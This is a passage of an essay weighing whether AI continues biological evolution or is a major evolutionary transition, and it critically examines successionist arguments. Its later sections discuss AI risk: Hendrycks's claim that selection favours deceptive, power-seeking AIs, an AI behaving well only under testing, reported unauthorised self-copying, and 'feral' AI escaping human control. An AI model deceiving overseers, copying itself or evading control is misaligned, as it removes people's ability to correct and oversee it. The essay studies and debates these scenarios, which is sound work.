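A better argument for a direction is that transitions are hard to undo. A mitochondrion with 37 genes can't go back to living alone. If lineages can gain a level of organisation but almost never lose one, the average number of levels will rise even if gains are rare and nothing favours them. Suppose a lineage has a 1% chance of gaining a level every hundred million years and no chance of losing one. After three billion years, about 26% of lineages will have gained at least one. That would be a real direction in evolution, but towards more levels of organisation rather than greater intelligence.

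Even these transitions sometimes reverse. Yeasts are mostly single-celled but descend from many-celled fungi, and some sweat bees have gone back from living in colonies to nesting alone. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread from one animal to another. They began as ordinary body cells and are now independent lineages that have outlived the animals they came from.

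McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, ask what is supposed to increase from one major transition to the next. They take seriously the common feeling that life has ascended towards humans, and consider whether intelligence, energy use or fitness might be what increases. But the list of transitions mixes different kinds of event. The genetic code and language changed how information passes between generations, but neither joined independent organisms into a new one. Okasha, in *Major Evolutionary Transitions*, reports McShea and Simpson's worry that an author can add almost any event that seems important enough. He would keep only the cases in which free-living units combined into a larger unit. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* names four uncontroversial transitions under that definition: the first protocells, cells with nuclei,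 many-celled organisms and colonies with non-breeding members.

Szathmáry replies that the theory was always about both inheritance and the formation of new individuals, and that nobody claimed every transition had every feature. That is a fair defence of the list as a guide to research, but it doesn't support a single scale with AI at the top.

The shorter list is more consistent, but it leaves out language, the only transition unique to humans. Counting levels of organisation also gives high ranks to living things that are not the most intelligent on Earth. An ant colony ranks above a solitary mammal, as does the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of many-celled animals so closely joined that it looks like one jellyfish. Some algae also rank high because they contain the remains of another alga, which had itself swallowed a third.

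The other half of the theory, about how information is stored, gives successionists more support. Life has stored hereditary information in RNA, then in DNA, and then partly in language, and computers could plausibly come next. Szathmáry himself thinks that most of the important change in our species now happens in culture. But writing and printing might also count as transitions by this standard, and neither replaced the people who used it. People who learned to speak also continued to pass on their genes. AI could therefore be a major transition in how information is stored without replacing humanity.

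### Five kinds of nervous system

Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, offer a separate list that is closer to what successionists care about. They ignore particular abilities, such as language or imagination, because biologists tend to pick whichever ones make humans look special. They look instead at how information moves through a nervous system:

| Type | Examples | How information moves | What it helped to make possible |
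|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydras, jellyfish | Between nearby sensors and muscles, with no brain | Getting used to a harmless stimulus |
| Centralised | Flatworms, nematodes | From the senses through a brain to the body | Learning that combines several senses |
| Recurrent | Insects | In loops, so that results feed back into earlier stages | Linking events separated in time |
| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses | Through several loops working in parallel | Predicting the results of actions over different timescales |
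| Reflective | Humans | Along routes that the brain can reorganise to suit the task | Using symbols to work out and share new procedures |

These changes didn't create new individuals, since a worm with a brain is still one worm. Barron and colleagues call them major because each one changed what could evolve afterwards.

Barron and colleagues suggest that each change first spread because it did an existing job with fewer resources, not because of what it later made possible. For example, instead of passing once through ten layers of nerve cells, a signal might pass ten times through one layer. This loop is slower but needs fewer cells, and so less energy. Once in place, it can also keep information active for a while, which makes a new kind of memory possible. Barron and colleagues present this only as a possible explanation, because brains don't fossilise.

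The scheme does imply a limited order, since recurrent loops are powerful only in an animal that already has a central nervous system. But many animals do well without the later transitions. Barron and colleagues describe their transitions as "cumulative but not progressive", and as a tree rather than a stack with humans at the top. A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a honeybee learns its way around after a few short flights. Flexible thinking would be of little use to an animal that lives for only a few weeks.

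Computers don't fit at the end of this sequence either. Barron and colleagues compare reflection to a program that can change its own code, and note that ordinary computers already allow this because they store their programs in memory. Computers therefore had the defining feature of the last stage decades before they could navigate as well as an insect. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) provides a better map, which places cells, brains, machines and combinations of them along several dimensions at once, so there is no single line on which AI could be further along. The known systems form clusters with large gaps between them, which Solé and colleagues attribute to accidents of history, physical limits and the difficulty of building some designs.

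### AI as a partner

Some researchers think AI is part of a major transition because it is merging with us. The best known is Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whose team watched self-copying programs arise from random code. Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) reports his view that human intelligence began to grow rapidly when people started living and cooperating in societies, which he considers a major transition. *What Is Intelligence?*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of one of his talks, describes brains and AI as part of one continuing process, "computational symbiogenesis". *Symbiogenesis* is the merging of organisms to form new ones.

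Agüera y Arcas thinks such mergers are far more common than Maynard Smith and Szathmáry suggested. In Antikythera's *What Is Intelligence?*, a published conversation, his examples are viruses whose genes have become part of their hosts' DNA and termites, which need gut microbes to digest wood. Counting these cases as mergers makes it easier to count AI as one, but it also makes the label less informative. People and wheat depend on each other too, but nobody thinks they are becoming one organism, which would require the partners to reproduce together.

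Szathmáry gives a rough test for whether a transition has begun: units that used to reproduce independently join up, they achieve something together that they couldn't apart, and a new form of inheritance appears. People and AI already meet the second condition. But they don't meet the first, because AI systems have never been organisms that reproduced independently, or the third, because children don't inherit AI systems from their parents.

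### The red and green bacteria

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains how natural selection might come to act on human–AI pairs. The pairs would have to differ, reproduce and resemble their parents. His main idea, *ecological scaffolding*, is that outside conditions can impose these properties on partners that have not evolved them. He imagines microbes that form mats around the reeds in a pond. When one mat sinks, cells from another drift over and start a new mat on the empty reed. The mats now have offspring, although the cells have not evolved any ability to produce new mats.

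Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested the idea for unrelated partners, using two strains of bacteria that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. They filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of each. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used two samples of about 100 cells from each to start 60 new wells. They chose the wells at random in one version and chose those closest to an even mixture, which looks yellow, in the other. They repeated this 35 times over 70 days.

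When they chose at random, the green bacteria took over every well because they grew faster. When they chose by colour, the mixtures survived. A rough calculation shows why both results make sense. Suppose the ratio of green to red rises by 20% in each cycle. After 35 cycles it would be:

$$1.2^{35} \approx 590$$

With 590 green cells for each red one, a sample of 100 would usually contain no red cells. But sampling also means that wells start with different mixtures. A sample of 100 cells from an even mixture will typically contain between 45 and 55 green ones. Green's share would grow from 50% to about 55% in one cycle, so some wells that started with fewer green cells would end up close to even. By breeding only from the most even wells, the experimenters could cancel out green's advantage every cycle.

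So a rule imposed from outside can hold two competitors together. The experiment didn't show them becoming a new individual, because the bacteria stayed together only while the outside selection continued. Rainey expects that further selection would favour cells that maintain the balance themselves. This happens in mathematical models, where the mixtures stay balanced even after the outside selection stops.

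### From bacteria to families

For humans, Rainey's scaffold is a law requiring everyone to have a personal AI device and, when a child is born, the contents of a parent's device to be copied to the child's. Human–AI pairs would then have offspring that resembled them in both parts. If some pairs raised more children than others, selection would act on the partnership, and Rainey expects people to become increasingly dependent on their devices. He thinks copying from one parent would work best, for the same reason as with mitochondria. He also fears that governments or religious groups would tamper with what was passed on.

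People have long depended on tools without merging with them. Rainey notes that hammers, like AI, affect survival and improve over the generations, but he argues that AI and its user can adapt to each other much faster because AI can learn from the user and respond at once.

He calls such a transition "imminently realizable", which seems too strong. Although the law could come quickly, the evolution would be slow. Thirty-five cycles took the bacteria 70 days, but thirty-five human generations would take about 900 years. A rule about copying devices would have to stay in force all that time, through every change in the technology.

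Inheritance is a bigger problem. Companies run today's leading AI systems centrally and update them for everyone, so a child's assistant is about as similar to a stranger's as to a parent's. Rainey says that humans and their gut microbes would evolve as one unit only if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and picked up none later. By that standard, humans and a shared AI service would not evolve as one unit, because children get the service from a company rather than inheriting it from their parents.

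His 2026 paper addresses this by separating three possibilities. Central AI systems that don't reproduce, roughly what exists now, could change the conditions in which people evolve but would not form a new individual with them. AI systems that copied themselves with variation could become partners, as the ancestor of mitochondria did, though Szathmáry, with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels, has warned of the dangers of AI that can evolve. And AI passed from parent to child could become part of human development. Rainey thinks this last one is the clearest candidate for what he calls an *autogenic transition*, in which a lineage combines with something it produced itself. He suggests that people could easily miss such a transition, because the new part would look like a tool.

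He also describes a version that doesn't depend on families. Companies compete, but they don't normally have offspring. If an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit staff and run a very similar company. Competition would then favour the human–AI companies that copied themselves most reliably, and those companies would keep the employees who followed the system's instructions. This version seems more realistic than the law about devices, since founding a company takes much less time than raising a child. But unlike mitochondria, employees can resign, and they can have children without the company's help.

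Rainey admits that all this is speculative, but one way to look for early signs of a transition is to check whether humans are becoming simpler. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, points out that organisms usually become simpler when they become parts of something larger. A cell in an animal's body, for example, tends to have fewer kinds of parts than a free-living single cell. McShea finds little evidence that this has happened to humans. This suggests that no transition has gone very far, but it can't rule one out, because he was writing about human societies, not AI, and the simplification might come late in a transition.

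### Absorbed but not discarded

Even if humans and AI did become a new kind of individual, the standard examples don't suggest that humans would disappear. The bacterium that became mitochondria lost its independence and nearly all its genes, but its descendants live inside almost every animal and plant cell. Bodies still consist of cells, and ant colonies still consist of ants. Relatives that didn't merge often did well too. According to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*, "transition" doesn't mean that the new kind of organism replaces the simpler one, since the two come to live alongside each other. Since the major transitions were mergers, a successionist who calls AI the next one is citing a poor precedent for replacement.

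The closest thing to a replacement happened very early. Most biologists think RNA carried life's hereditary information before DNA did. Every cell still uses RNA, for instance to build proteins, so it survived in a lesser role. But no known cell keeps its genes in RNA, so the organisms that did have either died out or changed beyond recognition. This is better evidence for Moravec's idea of a takeover than his example of clay crystals, which he took from Cairns-Smith.

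How comforting this is depends on what one hopes will survive. Rainey warns that the lineage that starts a transition may not end up in charge. In the first cell with a nucleus, the archaeon's side became the control centre and the bacterium became the mitochondria, which supply power. Humans could end up like the mitochondria, and having made the AI "would confer no protection". He and the biologist Michael Hochberg were more hopeful in 2025. According to the German science news service idw, they think that many transitions reduced the parts' autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of life, and that the outcome for humans will depend more on governments and institutions than on technology. But that stability belongs to the whole. Cells and bees are "not discarded" as kinds, but many individuals are. A human body stays stable partly by killing tens of billions of its own cells every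 day, and a honeybee colony throws out its males in autumn to save food.

A larger whole can also lose one of its parts. In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and her colleagues described *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, which has no mitochondria. Its ancestors had them, but lost them after more than a billion years of partnership because the cell no longer needed them. It gets its energy in other ways, and genes it had acquired from bacteria took over the last essential job its mitochondria did.

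Mitochondria have lasted almost everywhere else because cells can't easily do without them. The precedent would apply to humans only if AI systems needed something from us that they couldn't get more easily elsewhere. It also leaves out the encounters that never became partnerships. Amoebas, for example, swallow bacteria every day and nearly always digest them.

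## Is AI development a continuation of biological evolution?

Major transitions such as the origin of cells with nuclei give little support to the idea that AI is the next stage of evolution. A successionist could make the simpler claim that AI improves by the same process that enlarged brains. If natural selection produced human intelligence and is now producing machine intelligence, step 3 of the successionist argument doesn't need a merger between humans and AI.

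The idea that machines will continue biological evolution is nearly as old as the theory of evolution. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world". In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that many such predictions assumed that natural selection drives life towards perfection. Without that assumption, the claim depends on how companies make AI models.

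### Variation, heredity and reproduction

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. None of them requires DNA, or even life. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI meets all three.

Training, which gives a model most of its abilities, does not meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection. A modern AI model is a network with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer gives the network some text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this a huge number of times. There is only one network throughout, and it has no offspring. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language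 Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) therefore compares training to the development of one organism, not the evolution of a population. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes a partial likeness to selection, because training starts with random weights and strengthens the useful ones. But training has no equivalent of mutation to add new variation later.

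The conditions fit better when applied to a series of models. Companies usually build a new model with code, data and methods from earlier ones, and sometimes start from an earlier model's weights. Dalla Riva argues that such lineages can undergo natural selection, though each condition works differently than it does in animals:

| Condition | Animals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutations and new mixtures of genes, which arise whether or not they help | Mostly changes that engineers expect to help |
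| Heredity | Genes from one or two parents | Weights, code, data and methods, some of them from rival companies |
| Differences in reproduction | Some animals leave more surviving young | Companies copy and build on some models and retire others |

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that modern AI lacks heritable variation, because a single large model can't generate variants of itself. That is true of one model, but engineers supply the variation when they build the next one.

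Natural selection needs variation, and copying a model doesn't produce any. A company with millions of users runs many copies of a model at once, but they are all identical. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) points out that a model that copied its own weights exactly would replicate but could not evolve. Retiring a model also differs from an animal dying without young, because the company can use the data and methods from an unpopular model in its next one.

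Some parts of AI development behave like a biological population. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, studied models that learn from the output of other models. The simplest case exactly matches the Wright–Fisher process, the standard mathematical model of genetic drift, but drift has no tendency to increase intelligence. Adding real data has the same effect as immigration, and the effect depends on the number of real examples rather than their share of the total.

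Boudry and Friederich follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in treating natural selection as a matter of degree. On their account, AI meets the minimum conditions but is far from a typical case, because developers copy heavily between lineages, AI changes in large leaps, and its designers can partly foresee the results. Dalla Riva similarly concedes that his model's assumptions are more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial AI.

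### Why AI is improving

AI capability is rising quickly in most companies' models at once. By the definition used earlier for organisms, this would count as a driven trend, but people are driving it. Investors pay for more computing power and more researchers, the researchers find better designs and training methods, and companies choose the models that perform best. AI now does some of the work. In Hintze's study, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code and ran every experiment, while Hintze gave it instructions and checked the results.

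Hendrycks cites the *Price equation* to show that natural selection doesn't depend on biology. The same equation can separate the effect of selection from the effect of deliberate improvement:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here *z* is a trait, such as a test score, and *w* is the number of successors. The covariance term, Cov, measures selection, which raises the average when high scorers leave more successors. The other term measures how much successors differ from their parents.

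Suppose a company has three models that score 50, 60 and 70. It builds no successors to the worst, one to the middle model and two to the best. If each successor matched its parent's score, the average would rise from 60 to 66.7. If engineers instead used more computing power and better data to make each successor score 15 points higher than its parent, the average would rise to 81.7, and selection would account for less than a third of the improvement.

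In animals, the equation's term for differences between parents and offspring is usually small, and often negative for a useful trait, because mutations arise regardless of what would help and most of those that have any effect are harmful. In AI, engineers work to make this term large and positive. Being described by the same equation doesn't make the two the same process.

A technological trend can't be evidence for a biological trend if the two have different causes. Aircraft became much faster during the twentieth century, but this didn't show that birds tend to get faster. Similarly, better AI models can't show that brains tend to grow. The success of AI also doesn't change the fact that bats had no sustained trend towards larger brains.

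Progress in AI isn't a product of a biological trend. Computer scientists have worked on AI since the 1950s, about three human generations, which is far too short for human brains to have evolved much. If all funding for AI research stopped, progress would slow sharply, even if every species of mammal were evolving a larger brain.

AI is a consequence of evolution, since evolution produced the brains that invented it. That does not make AI the next stage of life, because the same brains also invented the bicycle. Richard Sutton partly accepts that AI development differs from biological evolution, since he sees design taking over from replication.

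### Technology as cultural evolution

A successionist could reply that evolution includes culture. People inherit tools and ideas as well as genes, and some tools and ideas spread more than others. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example. Early browsers such as Mosaic could show only simple pages, and later browsers added features and drew users away from them. Internet Explorer once dominated, but people abandoned it as it became slow and incompatible with many websites. Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

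AI clearly belongs to cultural evolution in this sense. It continues a history of technology that began with stone tools, and tools have become much more powerful since then. But this is a trend in what one group of closely related species has made, and it mostly depends on people learning from one another. It would exist even if brains hadn't grown in any other group of animals, so it doesn't support the claim that AI continues a trend found across life.

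Cultural evolution does not always favour what is intelligent or good for people. Hendrycks's most extreme example is Nazism, which spread from mind to mind and then led to the deaths of millions of Germans, the people the Nazis claimed to favour.

Cultural change has also become less like natural selection over time. Boudry and Friederich call this "de-Darwinizing", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Early builders could copy structures that had stayed up, whereas modern engineers calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it. AI development is among the most planned kinds of cultural change, although nobody fully understands how the finished models work.

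### Would selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, uses Darwinian reasoning to warn about AI. He calls an AI selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense when it leaves its eggs for another bird to raise.

Hendrycks argues that companies and armies will hand more and more decisions to AI, because those that refuse will lose to rivals, and that they will prefer AIs with fewer scruples. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law can do everything a law-abiding AI can and more, so it will usually perform better and people will copy it more. An AI generation could eventually take minutes, so millions could pass in a human lifetime. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be deceptive and seek power, even if some developers build kinder ones.

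Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad conditions to show that AI evolves, but he bases his prediction that AI will be selfish on evolution in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. They think AI is more like a domesticated species, which biologists usually define as one whose reproduction people control. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, so they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. But people have often killed dogs that attacked humans, or stopped those dogs from breeding, so selection favoured obedience. AI companies have similar reasons to correct or withdraw models that misbehave.

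AI could be domesticated and still be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred some dogs for fighting and that an army could do the same with AI.

Domestication is also evidence against a general drive towards intelligence. Dogs vastly outnumber wolves, yet they have smaller brains. When people control reproduction, selection favours whatever they want, which is mostly meat for pig farmers and intelligence for AI companies.

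Competition might still lead breeders to produce something none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries, because customers cared about safety and governments enforced standards. They accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are obscure. But for most of history plant breeders didn't understand heredity either, and although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident, they never produced selfish ones.

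Unlike a potato, though, an AI might work out what its breeder is looking for, and it could behave well during tests and differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would need selfish goals before it had a reason to hide them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to Hendrycks's claim about natural selection, but it doesn't rule out that training could give an AI such goals in some other way, a possibility they deliberately leave aside. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI would be very dangerous if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

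### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper in PNAS on evolvable AI, meaning systems that copy themselves with inherited variation and so undergo natural selection. They distinguish two scenarios in the abstract, which The Living Library reprints. In a *breeder* scenario, people decide which AIs are fit and control their reproduction. In an *ecosystem* scenario, selection arises from the AIs' surroundings and people lose control. They expect an ecosystem to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

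Szathmáry thinks evolvable AI could be a new major transition in evolution, but he considers it dangerous. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, he warned that it might "replace or at least dominate humans", and his team wants AI reproduction to stay under complete central control.

The two sides disagree mainly about how close an ecosystem scenario is. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests the result. Successful agents can become better at improving agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see techniques like this as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still decide which agents have successors, because they set the tests. He seems right about this case. People can still do the selecting even when AI helps to produce the variation.

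Boudry's essay quotes several objections to comparing AI with domestic animals. One is that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which hardly affect whether people can control them, but people select AI for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what lets humans control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best players without becoming harder to control. This comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose chess moves, whereas companies are building AI agents to act on computers with little supervision.

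Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that no single breeder is in charge. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter the model. Boudry compares this to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a central plan. He adds that breeders with different aims are less likely to produce the same dangerous type. This is reasonable, but without central control nobody can make every breeder careful, and one careless breeder could be enough to release a feral AI.

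Boudry published a shorter version of his case as a commentary in PNAS in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that even careful breeding can fail, because breeders have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour and may never see a rare but catastrophic failure. Suppose a failure occurs once in every million uses. Ten thousand tests would miss it 99% of the time, but after 100 million uses it would have happened about 100 times. Boudry points out in a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, that dog breeders also judged only by appearance and behaviour. But a single bad dog can't do much damage, so dog breeders could safely learn from their mistakes.

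The reply also cites reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation. It describes this copying as a possible route to uncontrolled evolution, but not as a product of evolution.

If AI did go feral, attempts to remove it could make it harder to remove, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this, but expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping people to find the feral ones. He argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but a single group of fungi has probably driven about 90 amphibian species to extinction in the past half-century.

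Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, governments should prepare for the worst. Boudry replies that too much caution can also kill people, as when opposition to nuclear power led countries to burn more coal. Still, he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves, so the two sides disagree less in practice than they appear to.

AI could become dangerous without evolving. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* describes a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and two founders of AI research, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, argued that computers would evolve into humanity's successors. The essay replies that this can't happen unless computers reproduce without human help, and claims that without reproduction they could never threaten humanity's existence. The reply is correct about evolution,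 but the second claim doesn't follow, because nuclear weapons can threaten humanity's existence without reproducing.

An evolving AI might not need to be very intelligent to be dangerous. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), another version of Boudry's argument, reports that both sides think the debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest that regulators instead ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" Regulators would check whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to it persist, what produces those changes, what selects among them, and what access it has to the outside world. A simple program could pass more of these checks than a brilliant model.

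### What gets copied

Experiments with simple replicators give some idea of what uncontrolled selection favours. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967) put RNA from a virus that infects bacteria in a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. They repeatedly moved a little of the mixture into a fresh tube. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its length.

In nature, the virus needs genes to infect bacteria and make new virus particles. In the test tube, the experimenters supplied everything needed for copying, so the genes only slowed it. At a constant copying speed, a molecule 17% of the original length takes about a sixth of the time to copy. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final RNA had lost all three of its original genes but kept the part the enzyme recognises.

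The same method could also produce a new ability. When the team added a chemical that interferes with copying, the RNA became more resistant to it within 25 transfers.

The biologist Thomas Ray found something similar in Tierra, a virtual world he created around 1990. His first program had 80 instructions and could copy itself, using the computer's memory and processing time. Parasites with only 45 instructions soon evolved. They had lost the instructions for copying and used those of their neighbours. Other programs then evolved resistance to the parasites, and some exploited them. This was an arms race, but it didn't produce anything that could solve problems in general.

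The best evidence on the other side comes from Avida, a later virtual world. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues rewarded programs that could perform logical operations on numbers with extra processing time, which let them copy themselves faster. The hardest operation was to compare two numbers digit by digit and report where they matched. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only the hardest did.

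Experiments with Avida show that blind mutation and selection can build complex abilities if the steps towards them are also useful. But the experimenters chose what to reward. Some natural environments also reward certain kinds of problem-solving, but not all do. Grouse, for example, survive northern winters with small brains.

In Hintze's experiments with tiny language models, one lineage was selected for copying accurately with few resources. It reduced the resources needed per copy more than 20,000-fold, but lost its attention layer, the part that lets modern language models relate different words in a text. Another lineage, selected for skill at a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones, learned to play perfectly and to use its memory. In a separate experiment that rewarded only fast copying, a mutant that could not produce working offspring took over, and the population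 died out.

Traits that didn't affect selection decayed. One lineage could answer 100 factual questions at the start but only 84 after 300 steps. This suggests a limit to domestication. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication isn't always a one-way process. A feral AI would start with the obedience its makers had given it, but its descendants would probably lose that obedience over many generations unless it helped them spread.

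Even evolution can stop. Twelve of Hintze's populations stopped mutating altogether because exact copies avoided harmful mutations, but this also left the populations unable to adapt.

These experiments are much simpler than the world a feral AI would face. People would try to delete it, and outwitting them might require intelligence, so an arms race with human defenders could favour cleverer AIs for a time. But selection would still favour whatever got copied most, and cleverness is only one way to achieve that. The computer worm Slammer, for example, was only 376 bytes long and did nothing except spread, but in January 2003 it infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes.

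## Would a trend towards intelligence make human replacement inevitable?

The evidence so far gives little support to a general trend towards intelligence, or to the idea that AI continues one. But suppose that both claims are true. According to step 4 of the successionist argument, the replacement of humanity is then inevitable. People who say this often run together three different predictions:

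1. Systems more intelligent than humans will exist.
2. Those systems will hold most of the power.
3. Humans will cease to exist.

Each of these could come true without the next. A government could use a superintelligent system as an adviser and give it no authority. Humans hold nearly all the power over wolves, but wolves still exist. A trend towards intelligence bears directly only on whether more intelligent systems will exist.

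A biological trend would also be far too slow to matter here. Hominin brains grew unusually fast, yet they took about two million years to double in size. At that rate, a brain of 1,400 millilitres would gain about 0.05 millilitres, or roughly one drop of water, in a century.

### Laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper spent much of his career attacking *historicism*, the belief that history moves by fixed laws towards a definite end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he accused historicists of confusing laws with trends. A scientific law has the form "if X happens, then Y happens" and applies everywhere, while a trend only describes what has happened in a particular place and period.

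A law can't predict an event by itself. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes Popper's example of a thread that can hold one pound. The thread will break if someone hangs a two-pound weight from it, but the law is still true if nobody does.

A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. For example, airliners got faster for decades, until Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound. Supersonic flight was still physically possible in 2003, but airlines retired Concorde that year because it cost too much to run and too few people were buying tickets. Passengers went back to flying at less than half its speed.

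Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated, changes little and repeats itself, none of which is true of human society. He also argued that the course of history depends partly on what people will discover, which nobody can know in advance.

Some of Popper's argument goes too far. He thought nobody could test a law about the evolution of life because it has happened only once, but biologists can compare many separate lineages, as they have done with backbones and brains. People can also predict that a discovery will happen without knowing its details, as many did with powered flight. The philosopher Hudelson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible.

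Popper's distinction leaves open whether AI will replace humanity, but it means that anyone who calls replacement inevitable has to say which conditions it depends on and why those conditions will last. Richard Sutton has at least tried to do this.

### Sutton's four premises

Sutton gave Patel four reasons to expect succession:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
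2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

These premises are about competition and politics, not evolution. The argument would be just as strong if animals' brains had been shrinking for the past hundred million years, so a successionist who accepts it doesn't need an evolutionary trend.

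To make succession inevitable, all four premises have to be close to certain. If each had an 85% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only about even:

$$0.85^4 \approx 0.52$$

Countries can sometimes restrain themselves without a world government, even though humanity is disunited today. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries that agreed on little else phased out nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The economist Robin Hanson, who also expects AI to take over from humans, worries that the world will become too united. He says in Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* that his biggest fear is a world system strong enough to enforce rules against further expansion.

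Sutton may not need so strong a premise about understanding intelligence, because companies already build very capable AI without fully understanding how it works. But this weakens one of his reasons for welcoming the age of design, which is that designers would understand the minds they made.

Nothing known about computing limits machines to human-level intelligence. But researchers could choose to stop there, so this premise depends on the one about disunity. If the leading countries agreed on a limit and could enforce it, researchers might stop even though they could go further.

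The claim that the most intelligent things gain power is the weakest of the four. The physicists who built the atomic bomb took orders from politicians who could not have designed one. Human power over other species has grown enormously in the past 12,000 years without any growth in brains, because people became more numerous, better organised and more knowledgeable. A defender of Sutton could reply that the gap between humans and AI may come to resemble the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which matters much more than differences among people. AIs could also copy themselves and pool what the copies learn. This is a good reply, although Sutton himself warns that an AI that absorbed a copy's knowledge might also absorb viruses or hidden goals.

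People could also give AI power. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes people in the AI industry who hope to entrust society's direction to a benevolent AI. Competition might push companies to do something similar, as Hendrycks expects. Either way, AI would gain power through human actions, which other people could try to stop.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't imply extinction. Sutton allows that the successors might be augmented humans, and he wants the change to be voluntary, which makes sense only if people have some control over what happens.

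### Hanson's strange descendants

Hanson relies more on history. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (2016), he argued that robots are improving much faster than people, so they will eventually do almost every task better and earn almost all the pay for themselves or their owners. He thought this might take centuries. In the interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he adds that foragers replaced other primates, farmers replaced foragers and industrialists replaced farmers, and he expects the next new form to dominate as well.

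Hanson also thinks our descendants will be strange with or without AI. People from thousands of years ago might be impressed by modern technology but would be appalled that we had abandoned their gods and traditions. He expects future generations to depart just as far from what we value.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson calls AIs "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever passes behaviour from one generation to the next. He argues that for at least ten thousand years, most of these human "genes" have been in culture rather than DNA. AIs learn from human culture, so they inherit these "genes" and can pass them on to the AIs they build.

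This is the best answer to the objection that AIs have no parents. But the definition is so broad that it would also make pupils the descendants of their teachers. It also doesn't show that AIs will replace us, because children usually live alongside their parents for decades and don't cause their deaths.

Hanson's examples from history mostly involve people changing how they lived. He estimates that when farming reached a new region, about half of the farmers were newcomers and half were locals who had taken up farming. A forager could learn to farm, and a farmer could get a job in a factory, but a person can't become an AI. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a way around this, in which computers run copies of individual human brains. He gives that future at least a 1% chance.

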